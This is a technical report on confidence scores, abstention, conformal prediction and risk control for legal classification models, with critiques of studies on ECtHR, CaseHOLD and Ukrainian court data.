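Xin and colleagues had found the opposite on general-language tasks. Dropout variance did worse than top-label probability in nearly every comparison, for example with areas of 130.1 and 111.9 respectively for BERT on a question-answering dataset. It needed at least 20 runs to come close, and dropout rates above 0.01 made it worse. Santosh and colleagues note the conflict but do not resolve it. Their documents were much longer and could have several labels, and either difference might explain the conflict.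 An office that runs its own encoder can easily compare the two methods on its own documents, because Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining.

The choice of loss had a smaller effect. These are the average areas over all models and scores:

| Loss | Alleged articles | Violated articles, allegations supplied | Violated articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| With confident-error regularizer | 18.0 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
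| With calibration loss | 20.6 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Gambler's loss | 19.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 |

The paper recommends the regularizer and reports that it improved every selective measure on every task. The appendix does not support this for alleged articles, where the average area (lower is better) rose slightly. With top-label probability, LexLM-large's area rose from 17.92 to 25.65. On the other two tasks, the regularizer reduced the average area by 7% and 3%. The comparison with ordinary training also favored the regularizer, because the researchers chose the best of four penalty weights using the area itself. Replacing top-label probability with BALD reduced the area by 28% to 49%.

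The regularizer helped more with frequently violated articles than with rarely violated ones, perhaps because batches contained too few violations of the latter. The dropout scores ranked predictions better than top-label probability did, regardless of how often an article was violated.

### Legal pretraining and model size

Santosh and colleagues conclude that legal pretraining improves calibration, that too much text from the court being studied harms it, and that larger models are overconfident. Their measures cannot establish any of this, because they depend on how the predictions rank by confidence and not on how high that confidence is. The paper reports no calibration error, Brier score or average confidence. In the class-action test described earlier, the three legal models were worse calibrated than plain BERT before temperature scaling.

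The claims might still hold for ranking. The next table gives the average area over the four losses, first with top-label probability and then with BALD. InCaseLawBERT is CaseLawBERT further pretrained on Indian court documents.

| Model | Alleged articles | Violated articles, allegations supplied | Violated articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 / 18.6 | 19.8 / 11.9 | 19.4 / 13.4 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 21.5 / 17.2 | 18.6 / 10.8 | 15.1 / 11.4 |
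| LegalBERT | 25.8 / 17.3 | 22.4 / 11.3 | 19.9 / 11.9 |
| LexLM-base | 23.9 / 17.9 | 18.3 / 10.3 | 21.9 / 12.9 |
| LexLM-large | 24.4 / 15.1 | 25.5 / 9.5 | 26.5 / 10.5 |

BERT's average area across all four scores is the worst on each task. With top-label probability alone, however, BERT does better than LegalBERT on all three tasks and ranks second on two. In one pair of results for alleged articles, LegalBERT has an area of 28.42 and BERT has 21.94. Legal pretraining consistently helped only when the researchers also used dropout scores.

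The argument against pretraining on too much text from one court is based on how the smaller legal models ranked. InCaseLawBERT, which was pretrained on no ECtHR cases, did best, followed by LexLM-base and then LegalBERT, which had the largest share of ECtHR cases in its pretraining data. The proposed reason is that models pretrained on ECtHR judgments learn accidental features of their wording, which later make the models too confident. But LexLM-base and LegalBERT are nearly tied on two tasks, and LegalBERT does better on both when BALD is used.

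The models also differ in vocabulary and in the rest of their training text. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without ECtHR cases, which Santosh and colleagues acknowledge they lacked the computing power to do. InCaseLawBERT also had the lowest average macro-F1 on every task. A model that rarely reports violations of uncommon articles would make few errors on them and still score poorly on macro-F1, which might explain part of its good area. Shortcuts of this kind remain a concern in legal research, and *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies them for the UK Employment Tribunal.

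The effect of model size also depends on the score. LexLM-large had a higher average macro-F1 than LexLM-base on every task, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. It had the worst area on both violation tasks with top-label probability, but the best area on all three tasks with BALD. A developer who compared models only by top-label probability would therefore have rejected the model with the best ranking in the study.

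### BayesJudge

A second legal project from 2024, *BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues), tried to improve Monte Carlo dropout itself. It built on *To BAN or not to BAN* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020), which used dropout in BERT to find unreliable predictions about hate speech. *BayesJudge* added a kernel, which transforms the document's features so that the classifier can separate more complicated patterns. It also added a prior, or starting assumption, that governs how often dropout switches off parts of the model.

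In the best configuration, the prior had the weight of only 0.0001 earlier observations in each direction, so it added almost no information, although the paper presents prior knowledge as a main advantage of the method.

Azam and colleagues tested four encoders on the Overruling sentences and on an older ECtHR dataset, where the task was to classify whether the Court found any violation. They also trained the models on the original Overruling sentences and tested them on sentences that a ChatGPT-based tool had paraphrased. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), first for the earlier dropout method and then for BayesJudge.

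| Model | ECtHR | Overruling | Overruling, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.138 / 0.137 | 0.040 / 0.032 | 0.152 / 0.112 |
| LegalBERT | 0.140 / 0.139 | 0.023 / 0.022 | 0.125 / 0.073 |
| CaseLawBERT | 0.149 / 0.145 | 0.027 / 0.024 | 0.116 / 0.115 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 0.128 / 0.127 | 0.104 / 0.047 | 0.288 / 0.164 |

On the ECtHR cases, BayesJudge improved the Brier score by at most 0.004. The gains were often larger when the models had only a few training examples, but the resulting scores were poor. In the 15-shot ECtHR test, BayesJudge scored between 0.200 and 0.245. The more common label covered 65.8% of the test cases, so always giving it a probability of 0.658 would score 0.225, and only LegalBERT did better than that.

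Paraphrasing had a much larger effect than the choice of method. With BayesJudge, LegalBERT's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 91.1%, and with the earlier method it fell from 97.2% to 85.6%. The other three BayesJudge models lost 8 to 11 points. Most of the new errors were missed overrulings, the more dangerous kind. With the earlier method, LegalBERT recognised 97.9% of the original overruling sentences but only 72.7% of the paraphrased ones, though nearly all its overruling labels were correct.

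Confidence was not much help in spotting errors either. With the earlier method, LegalBERT's Brier score on the paraphrased sentences was 0.125 (lower is better). It would have scored 0.123 by giving every sentence the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy of 85.6%. BayesJudge did better, at 0.073.

Some of the apparent errors may occur because the paraphrase changed the legal meaning. In one example, a court's statement that it will "disapprove the decisions" of another district was paraphrased as "disagree with" them. A court can disagree with a decision without overruling it, so the original label may no longer fit. A lawyer would have to check that each paraphrase has the same legal effect as the original before anyone could measure how much the wording matters.

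### Rewriting uncertain passages

Azam and colleagues also propose an automatic alternative to human review. They took the passages CaseLawBERT was least certain about, had ChatGPT rewrite them with more legal vocabulary, and ran the classifier on the new versions. Accuracy on these passages rose by 20%, or by 27% when ChatGPT also expanded the text. The 27% gain applies only to the uncertain predictions, though the paper's summary describes it as a gain in the accuracy of the model's predictions. If the uncertain predictions covered 5% of all documents and the gain is in percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points.

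The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of adding legal terms. The paper reports that predictions in the model's most uncertain range, with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, tended to be wrong. If most labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, reversing all of them would also raise accuracy. Rewriting some confident passages too, or rewriting uncertain ones without adding legal terms, would help show whether the vocabulary made the difference.

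The paper's own example shows that expanding a passage can add wording that changes its content. The original passage reports the state's argument that a suspect's second statement was admissible, and CaseLawBERT wrongly labelled it as an overruling. The expanded version led to the right label, but it also added that the statement should be admitted "in accordance with established legal principles", a phrase that isn't in the original. A chatbot could also turn "we disagree with" into "we overrule", which would settle the legal question before the text reached the classifier.

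Having a chatbot reword a passage is not an acceptable substitute for human review where the label has legal consequences. Rewording adds no evidence about what the court did, whereas a reviewer can find that evidence in the full opinion. Rewording might still be useful for testing whether the label is stable. If the label changes, the office can send the original passage to a person.

Azam and colleagues acknowledge that BayesJudge becomes overconfident as training data grows, even when it is wrong. This limits its value to an office with thousands of labelled documents.

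### Evidence from newer models

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the 2024 comparison on current legal models. Monte Carlo dropout is still used in other fields. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), it gave about 98% accuracy at 95% coverage on brain scans, while a confidence method that needs less computation failed. But dropout requires switching off parts of the network, which customers of a hosted language model normally cannot do. The nearest equivalent is to sample several answers and check whether they agree.

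*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares separate confidence scores with TruthRL, a method that trains the model itself to decide when to abstain. The tests used three open models and three sets of factual questions, and every method rejected the same share of answers. When the score was the model's own probability, 59.5% of the rejected answers would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures whether sampled answers agree in meaning, and 84.3% with TruthRL.

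If abstention leaves the answers themselves unchanged, selective risk depends on this figure as follows:

R = (r − (1 − C) × G) / C

Here r is the error rate without abstention, C is coverage and G is the share of rejected answers that would have been wrong. For a model that would get 30% of all questions wrong without abstention and answers 70% of them, raising G from 59.5% to 84.6% cuts selective risk from about 17% to 7%. As in the ECtHR study, repeated runs identified errors much better than a single probability did.

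TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and then added a separate confidence score based on the model's internal activity. This approach had an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It also let users choose the confidence threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining. That choice matters in law because an error can be more serious for some users than for others.

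These results extend the case against building abstention into training, but they do not test gambler's loss. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites evidence that top-label probability can work well even for models trained with gambler's loss, so a developer who has trained such a model should try both top-label probability and the model's learned abstention score.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals. Refitting a separate confidence score to the newly trained model largely solved the problem. An office that updates its classifier should refit any such score and choose its threshold again.

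Calibration and ranking still differ in current systems too. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that Laya, an open decision model, could have a competitive Brier score but still be poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones. The confidence scores of Jev, another decision model, were more useful for choosing which decisions to review.

On ECtHR cases, newer and larger models have not clearly improved ranking. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with a simple classifier based on word frequencies on 200 cases, half with each outcome. A randomly chosen violation case received a higher score than a randomly chosen no-violation case 83.0% of the time with Opus, 85.1% with GPT-5.5 and 83.7% with word frequencies. The differences are within the margin of error. These percentages measure how well the scores separate the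 two outcomes, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they rank predictions by correctness. The test did not include Monte Carlo dropout, the confident-error regularizer or legal pretraining.

How a developer combines evidence can matter more than the choice of model. The two models had calibration errors of 0.158 and 0.205 when each judged a whole case at once. Saka also had them score every paragraph and combined the scores with formulas for accumulating evidence, which raised the errors to about 0.46. The formulas assumed that 90% of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases were. Averaging the same paragraph scores gave errors of 0.160 and 0.125.

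Training on a legal task can greatly improve the calibration of a current open model. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions, some of which lacked a correct holding. Training on the correct answers reduced its calibration error from 0.504 to 0.023, and training on the probabilities of another model, Jev, reduced it to 0.025. Accuracy was 74.9% with the correct answers but 63.8% with Jev's probabilities. A firm without labelled data can therefore get a well-calibrated classifier by training on another model's probabilities. But at this lower accuracy, it would have to reject many more documents to reach the same selective risk, unless the scores also ranked errors much better.

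## Guaranteeing an error rate on accepted predictions

A law firm may want to promise a client that no more than 5% of the labels it accepts without review are wrong. Good confidence scores let the firm keep that promise while reviewing fewer documents, but they do not determine where to set the threshold. Conformal prediction is the best-known method with a guarantee, but its usual guarantee does not apply to the error rate among accepted predictions. Risk control does guarantee that rate, but for rare outcomes it needs more labelled cases than many legal datasets contain.

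### From confidence scores to sets of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and a chosen share of the sets should contain the true label. For example, an office that classifies whether the ECtHR found any violation might want 90% of its sets to contain the true outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure.

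1. The office sets aside 99 decided cases that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each case, it takes the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.70. With n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new case, it includes every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

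A case with a violation probability of 0.85 gets the set {violation}, because "no violation" has a probability of only 0.15. A case with a violation probability of 0.60 gets the set {violation, no violation}.

The procedure works because a new case's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the calibration results, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. This holds for any classifier as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases, but a poor classifier returns more sets that contain both outcomes.

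Singh and colleagues turn the sets into a reject option by having the system accept any set with exactly one label and send everything else to a person. Some sets can be empty. If the 90th result were 0.40, an outcome would need a probability of at least 0.60, so a case split 0.55 to 0.45 would get no label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat an empty set as a sign that the case is unlike earlier ones, and a two-label set as a sign that the case is ambiguous.

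With two labels and a cutoff of 0.70, a case gets a one-label set exactly when its top probability is above 0.70. In this case, conformal prediction is an ordinary confidence threshold chosen in a particular way. It is more useful when there are many labels, as with the 14 SCOTUS issue areas, because the set gives the reviewer a shortlist.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. This report uses "containment" for that share, because "coverage" already means the share of documents that receive a label.

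High containment is compatible with many accepted errors, because a set with both outcomes always contains the true one. Suppose 60 of 100 cases get both outcomes and 40 get one, and 10 of those 40 labels are wrong. Containment is 90%, as promised, but selective risk is 25%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula for two labels:

selective risk = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

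With α = 5%, no empty sets and one label on 29% of cases, selective risk is 0.05/0.29, or about 17%. An office can estimate this risk before it knows any of the new outcomes. If 1,000 new cases produce 10 empty sets and 290 one-label sets, the office expects 50 errors, 10 of which are the empty sets, so the estimate is (50 − 10)/290 = 13.8%. The formula is exact only when the true label arrives after every prediction. It needs a correction when the calibration sample is fixed, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had left this correction out.

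The guaranteed rate at which prediction sets contain the correct label is also an average over many possible calibration samples. With a target of 90%, the true rate for a single sample of 99 cases typically differs from the target by about three percentage points, and for a sample of 999 cases by about one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that the rate can vary considerably between kinds of case, above the target for some and below it for others.

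This averaging is worst for rare outcomes. A system that returned {violation} for every ECtHR test case would reach 89.8% containment. On the 15 non-legal datasets that Singh and colleagues tested, containment for the rarer label fell below 1% in the worst cases. Calibrating each label separately (Mondrian conformal prediction) raised the rarer label's containment by 61.7 percentage points on average. A separate cutoff at α = 5% needs at least 19 calibration cases with that label. If a label applies to 1% of documents, finding 19 cases takes about 1,900 documents.

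Calibrating each outcome separately still does not guarantee that a particular answer is reliable. In a set of 1,000 ECtHR cases, 898 of them with a violation, a 5% miss rate allows 45 violation cases to receive only the label "no violation". If 40 of the 102 true no-violation cases also receive only that label, more than half of the 85 "no violation" answers are wrong (45), even though each outcome meets its 95% target.

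### Putting an upper bound on accepted errors

In risk control, the office picks a threshold, counts the errors among the calibration cases that pass it, and calculates how high the true error rate on accepted predictions could plausibly be. It uses the threshold only if this upper bound is below its target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of this method for selective classification.

The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true selective risk is r, the chance that n accepted cases are all correct is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

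upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By the standard binomial calculation, 25 accepted cases without an error give an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate, which is too high to guarantee 5%. A 5% guarantee requires 59 accepted cases without an error, and each error raises the number needed.

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed to certify 10% | To certify 5% | To certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
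| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These figures count only accepted cases. If a classifier accepts 14% of documents, it takes about 420 calibration documents to produce 59 accepted ones. In the privilege example, where an error costs as much as 400 reviews, certifying a selective risk of 0.25% would take 1,197 accepted documents with no errors.

The bound applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If an office tries 20 thresholds on the same cases and keeps the most convenient one that passes, the chance that a bad threshold has passed by luck is more than 5%. A standard remedy is to fix the order of testing beforehand. The office starts with a strict threshold that still accepts enough cases, lowers it step by step, and stops at the first failure.

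A certified average error rate also does not replace the cost rule, because accepted predictions can have a selective risk of 5% while those just above the threshold are wrong 20% of the time. Some of these may be worth reviewing.

Several methods have similar names but control different quantities. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that standard conformal risk control bounds the average loss over all cases, including rejected ones. If the loss counts accepted errors and the classifier accepts 14% of cases, a 5% limit would allow 36% of the accepted labels to be wrong. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proposes a two-stage method that provides a guarantee for the accepted cases and is designed to keep their label sets small.

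Some legal classification systems limit the error observed on validation data without calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, built a system that decides whether a contract clause is sufficient evidence of compliance with a rule. Atri chose thresholds that kept the observed validation error at or below 2%, and the system then decided 96% to 98% of examples automatically. But only about 0.6% of the examples were positive, so a system that always answered "not compliant" would easily meet the limit while missing every clause that a compliance team was looking for. The limit would be more meaningful if it applied to an upper bound on the error rate for each label separately.

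### The ECtHR triage study

Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested conformal prediction and risk control on predicting whether the Court found any violation. A "reader" first scored each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pointed to a violation. Several formulas then combined the scores into one probability for the case. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the readers for the 200 balanced cases described earlier, and the word-frequency classifier was the reader for all 1,000 test cases.

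Combining the paragraph scores did not help the language models separate the two outcomes. The probability that a violation case scored higher than a no-violation case fell from 83.0% to 81.6% for Opus and from 85.1% to 78.3% for GPT-5.5. The word-frequency reader reached 83.1% with the same formulas. With only 200 cases, none of these differences is clearly more than chance.

The combination also raised the ECE to about 0.46 for both models, and one case shows how. A man had regular contact with his child until the mother sought to move the child abroad, and the domestic courts rejected his paternity claim as out of time. The Court found a violation, and Opus scored all nine paragraphs above 0.5, from 0.56 to 0.97. But one formula started from the 89.8% share of violations in the training data, so any paragraph scored below 0.898 counted as evidence against a violation. A score of 0.56 cut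 the odds of a violation to about a seventh. Five of the nine paragraphs fell below 0.898, and the final probability of a violation was 12%, compared with a plain average of 79% across the nine scores.

Saka then used conformal sets to decide which cases to accept. The table also shows the selective risk and the share of errors that random rejection would catch at the same coverage, both calculated from the published averages.

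| System | Test cases | Coverage | Errors caught | Caught by random rejection | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 200 | 51% | 69% | 49% | 14% |
| Opus, scores combined | 200 | 22% | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 200 | 59% | 68% | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, scores combined | 200 | 22% | 87% | 78% | 20% |
| Untuned system | 1,000 | 29% | 72% | 71% | 14% |
| Tuned system | 1,000 | 14% | 96% | 86% | 3% |

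The rise in caught errors from about 68% to 87%, which Saka presents as a gain in safety, comes mostly from rejecting more cases. The labels that the combined systems accepted were wrong more often than those of the language models alone. An office that used the combined systems would therefore review more cases and have less reason to trust the labels it accepted without review.

For the tuned system, Saka dropped the worst formula, recalibrated the scores, and used risk control to set a separate threshold for each of the two outcomes. At a required accuracy of 95%, this system reached the 96.8% accuracy on accepted predictions mentioned earlier, against 85.9% for the untuned system. The untuned system is a weak comparison, however, because it caught hardly more errors than random rejection would have. Saka does not compare the tuned system with a plain threshold on the average paragraph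 score, so it is unclear how much risk control itself contributed. The 1,000-case result also appears to rest on the word-frequency reader, since the two language models scored only 200 cases. If so, it is not evidence of how well a language model can choose which cases to pass on.

The published rates also let us calculate how often the system would be wrong if it had to answer every time. The untuned version caught 72.1% of its would-be errors, and the 27.9% that escaped made up 3.8% of all cases, so it would be wrong on about 13.6% of cases (0.038/0.279). The tuned version's figures give nearly the same result. Always answering "violation" would be wrong on only 10.2%. The tuned system's low selective risk shows that the scores still carry useful information, but abstention is partly making up for a classifier that is less accurate than a constant answer.

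### The guarantee for the rare outcome

Saka checked the guarantee on 200 random splits of the 1,000 cases, using one half to set the thresholds and the other to test them. The error rate was supposed to exceed its limit in no more than 5% of splits. It exceeded the limit in 1.5% of splits for violation cases and 46% for no-violation cases.

Saka blames the small number of no-violation cases, which the paper gives as about 75 per split, but the full test set has only 102, so each half contains about 51. Even if the system accepted all 51 and got every one right, the upper bound would be 5.7%, still above the 5% limit. The paper also gives the wrong bound for the smaller sample, 7% instead of 11.3% for 25 cases without an error.

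Too few cases cannot fully explain the missed guarantees. A valid procedure that lacks the evidence to certify a label should stop accepting it, which leads to more reviews rather than excess errors. One possible cause is that Saka searched a grid of thresholds for the highest coverage, apparently without correcting for the number tried. Another is noise in the test, because a single mistake among ten accepted cases gives a measured error of 10% even if the true rate is below 5%. Either way, an office with a test set of this size should send every "no violation" answer to a person until it has more decided cases.

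### Why changes in the law weaken the guarantee

Both methods assume exchangeability, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues define to mean that every ordering of the calibration cases and new cases is equally probable. The assumption fails if anything about a case reveals whether the court decided it before or after the office set its threshold.

Random splits satisfy this assumption because shuffling removes the order of the cases. According to Chalkidis and colleagues' description of the dataset, all of Saka's test cases come from 2017 to 2019, so the thresholds were never tested on cases from a later period. LexGLUE's development set covers 2016 and 2017, so a more realistic test could set thresholds on the earlier cases and check them on the later ones.

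An office sets its threshold on past cases and applies it to later ones, which may differ. Suppose a new statute shortens the deadline for an appeal from 60 days to 30. A classifier trained on the old cases will still label an appeal filed on day 45 as timely, with the same confidence as before, so no threshold on that confidence can separate the newly wrong labels from the right ones. An overruled precedent has the same effect on every classification that depends on it. Moving a classifier to another court can change the vocabulary, procedure and mix of outcomes all at once.

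Some of the change is gradual. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, split the training data of six legal tasks into an older and a newer half of equal size. Models trained on the newer half did better on later documents in every task. In the task of classifying which articles the ECtHR found violated, macro-F1 was 52.3 with the newer half and 47.7 with the older half. Training on all the cases raised it to 53.3, so the older cases were still useful.

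War changed Ukrainian law much faster. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions to classify whether a court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. The table gives the macro-F1 of one general-purpose model, XLM-R Base, for each combination of training and test period.

| Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
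|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on pre-war cases scored 20.3 points lower on cases from the full-scale invasion than on cases from its own period, and a larger version scored 27.2 points lower. Part of this loss arises because the wartime cases are harder, since even the model trained on them scored only 60.3. Out-of-date training data therefore accounts for about 13 of the 20 points, and about 18 of the 27 for the larger version. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), a simpler classifier lost 27.9 points over the same period, which the paper attributes partly to new criminal provisions and martial-law procedure.

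Models trained on wartime cases did well on pre-war ones. Ovcharov suggests that legal language is additive, since courts continue to apply old statutes alongside new ones. This explanation fits new laws that add to existing ones better than those that replace an old rule. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that language models, by contrast, did poorly on cases that depend on an earlier version of a statute. All nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old one. Newer models still had a gap, and more reasoning did not reliably close it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.6% on old-law cases at its lowest effort setting and 32.9% at its highest.

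Models can transfer just as poorly between courts. Ovcharov trained a model on Ukrainian cases with two possible outcomes and tested it on Swiss ones. Macro-F1 fell from 77.9 to 45.4, though the change of language may explain much of the drop.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. If confidence fell along with accuracy, a threshold would still offer some protection, because the system would pass more cases to people. The available evidence on statutes suggests that it may not. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models, without search tools, on provisions that legislatures had amended after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but none of its legal reasoning was correct. The models rarely declined to answer and mostly applied the superseded provisions with confidence.

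### Abstaining when the data have changed

Sometimes only the mix of documents changes, for instance when a court begins to hear more asylum cases but decides each kind as before. Under this change, called covariate shift, an office can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of conformal prediction for this situation. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2026) develops abstention rules for covariate shift that compare how likely a score is for right and wrong predictions. These rules consistently did better than existing ones on image and language tasks, none of which were reported as legal.

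Reweighting old cases does not help when the same facts now lead to a different legal result. A confidence score can also become less useful as conditions change. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested predictions of film ratings on later data. When confidence depended on the number of past observations, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three points, as often as with random abstention. With scores based on disagreement between several models, or on how recent the data were, accuracy fell at one or two points. Film ratings differ greatly from court decisions, but a legal classifier could fail for the same reason if thousands of old cases on a point of law make it confident about a rule that no longer applies.

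Retraining on newer cases is the most direct remedy. When Ovcharov trained the larger model on the three periods in chronological order, its wartime score rose by 19.0 points and it kept its performance on pre-war cases. Training in the reverse order lowered its wartime score by 12.2 points. After retraining, the office has to set its thresholds again, preferably on recent cases, but at 14% coverage, certifying a 5% error rate takes about 420 of them. The ECtHR test set gained about that many in a year, and the law may change again while an office collects them.

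Some methods for data that changes over time adjust the threshold after each error, which requires someone to find the errors. Reviewers see only the rejected documents, so the office must also check a random sample of the accepted ones. When the office knows of a change, such as a new statute or an overruling, it can immediately send every document the change might affect to a person, whatever the confidence score, until it has enough new decisions to reset the threshold.

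## When no label is right or the facts are missing

A confidence score compares the labels on a fixed list, given the text the classifier has read. It does not measure whether the list includes the right label or whether the text contains the legally decisive facts. Even a well-calibrated classifier with a carefully chosen threshold can therefore assign a label it has no basis for choosing.

### Three reasons to abstain

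Abstention makes sense when more than one label is plausible, when none of the labels applies, or when the file lacks a fact that the law requires. A threshold on the top label's score mainly catches the first case.

Suppose a model gives raw scores to the five holdings in a CaseHOLD question, and the softmax turns them into probabilities.

| Question | Raw scores | Top probability | At a threshold of 0.80 |
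|---|---|---|---|
| One holding clearly fits | 6, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95 | Accepted |
| Two holdings fit about equally well | 6, 5.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.62 | Rejected |
| The right holding is not on the list | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.83 | Accepted, and wrong |

The last row repeats the first question, but replaces the right holding with one that scores 0. The best remaining option fits poorly, though better than the others. Because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, its output doesn't show that the best score fell from 6 to 3. Real models can behave similarly. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that removing the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos hardly changed six models' confidence in the option they chose.

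A missing fact can be even harder to detect. Suppose an employer fires a worker for three absences, and the worker's right to unemployment benefits depends on whether they gave notice, which the file does not mention. If the agency denied 95% of similar claims in the past, a perfectly calibrated classifier will label this one "ineligible" with a confidence of 0.95. In about five of every 100 such claims, that label will deny benefits to a person who would have received them if someone had asked whether they gave notice.

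Each problem also needs a different response. A reviewer can often settle a close choice between two labels by reading the document more carefully. If no listed holding fits, a lawyer has to search for another authority. If a fact is missing from the file, someone has to contact the worker or the employer.

### CaseHOLD without the right holding

Demir added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", to all 5,314 CaseHOLD test questions. In 1,670 of them, chosen at random, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another question, which made "none" the correct answer. Demir picked each replacement for its similar wording, using the same rule that produced the dataset's other wrong options. The other 3,644 questions kept their correct holding.

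Two error rates describe the results:

wrong-pick rate = questions with no right holding where the model picks one anyway / all questions with no right holding

false-abstention rate = questions with a right holding where the model answers "none" / all questions with a right holding

Neither rate is enough alone, because a model that always answers "none" has a wrong-pick rate of zero. The open model Qwen3-8B came fairly close to doing that before fine-tuning, with a wrong-pick rate of 21.8% and a false-abstention rate of 58.1%.

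| Model | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 78.3% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 84.9% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 72.2% | 58.2% |
| *Text-generating models* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
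| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 74.6% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 70.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 77.6% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 75.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 67.4% | 50.1% |

In one question, a court declines to introduce a remedy that in hindsight looks better for the appellant, and cites *In re Bernal*. All six text-generating models chose a replacement holding about remedies a party had not pursued in time. Three of the four decision models correctly answered "none".

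Jev has the lowest wrong-pick rate in the table, but this rate excludes cases where a model picks a wrong holding when the right one is listed. Demir's figures imply that Jev made this error on about 12.6% of the questions with a right holding and Gemini on about 10.0%. Across all questions, Jev cited a wrong holding about 18% of the time and Gemini about 19%. Abstaining more often therefore prevented few wrong citations, and Jev made six times as many false abstentions as Gemini. At these error rates, Jev makes fewer wrong citations than Gemini only if the right holding is missing from more than about a quarter of the questions.

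A user can also adjust a decision model by setting a threshold on the probability it gives to "none". This probability distinguished questions with a right holding from those without one with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. pplx-decider had the highest AUROC, so it ranks the questions well, but by default it answers too readily for legal use and was wrong on more than half of the questions with no right holding. With its threshold set to match Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2%, it recognised 57.7% of these questions, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

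A text-generating model's stated confidence was a much less reliable warning. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding for 60% of the questions that had no right holding, and its average stated confidence in these picks was 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but Demir notes that a developer needs labelled questions to find such a threshold.

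### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also tested an agreement gate, which accepts an answer only if a text-generating model and a decision model choose the same option, and otherwise sends the question to a person. The table shows the results for Gemini and pplx-decider on 3,720 questions that Demir had not used to set any thresholds. Costs are per 100 questions and measured in reviews.

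| | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
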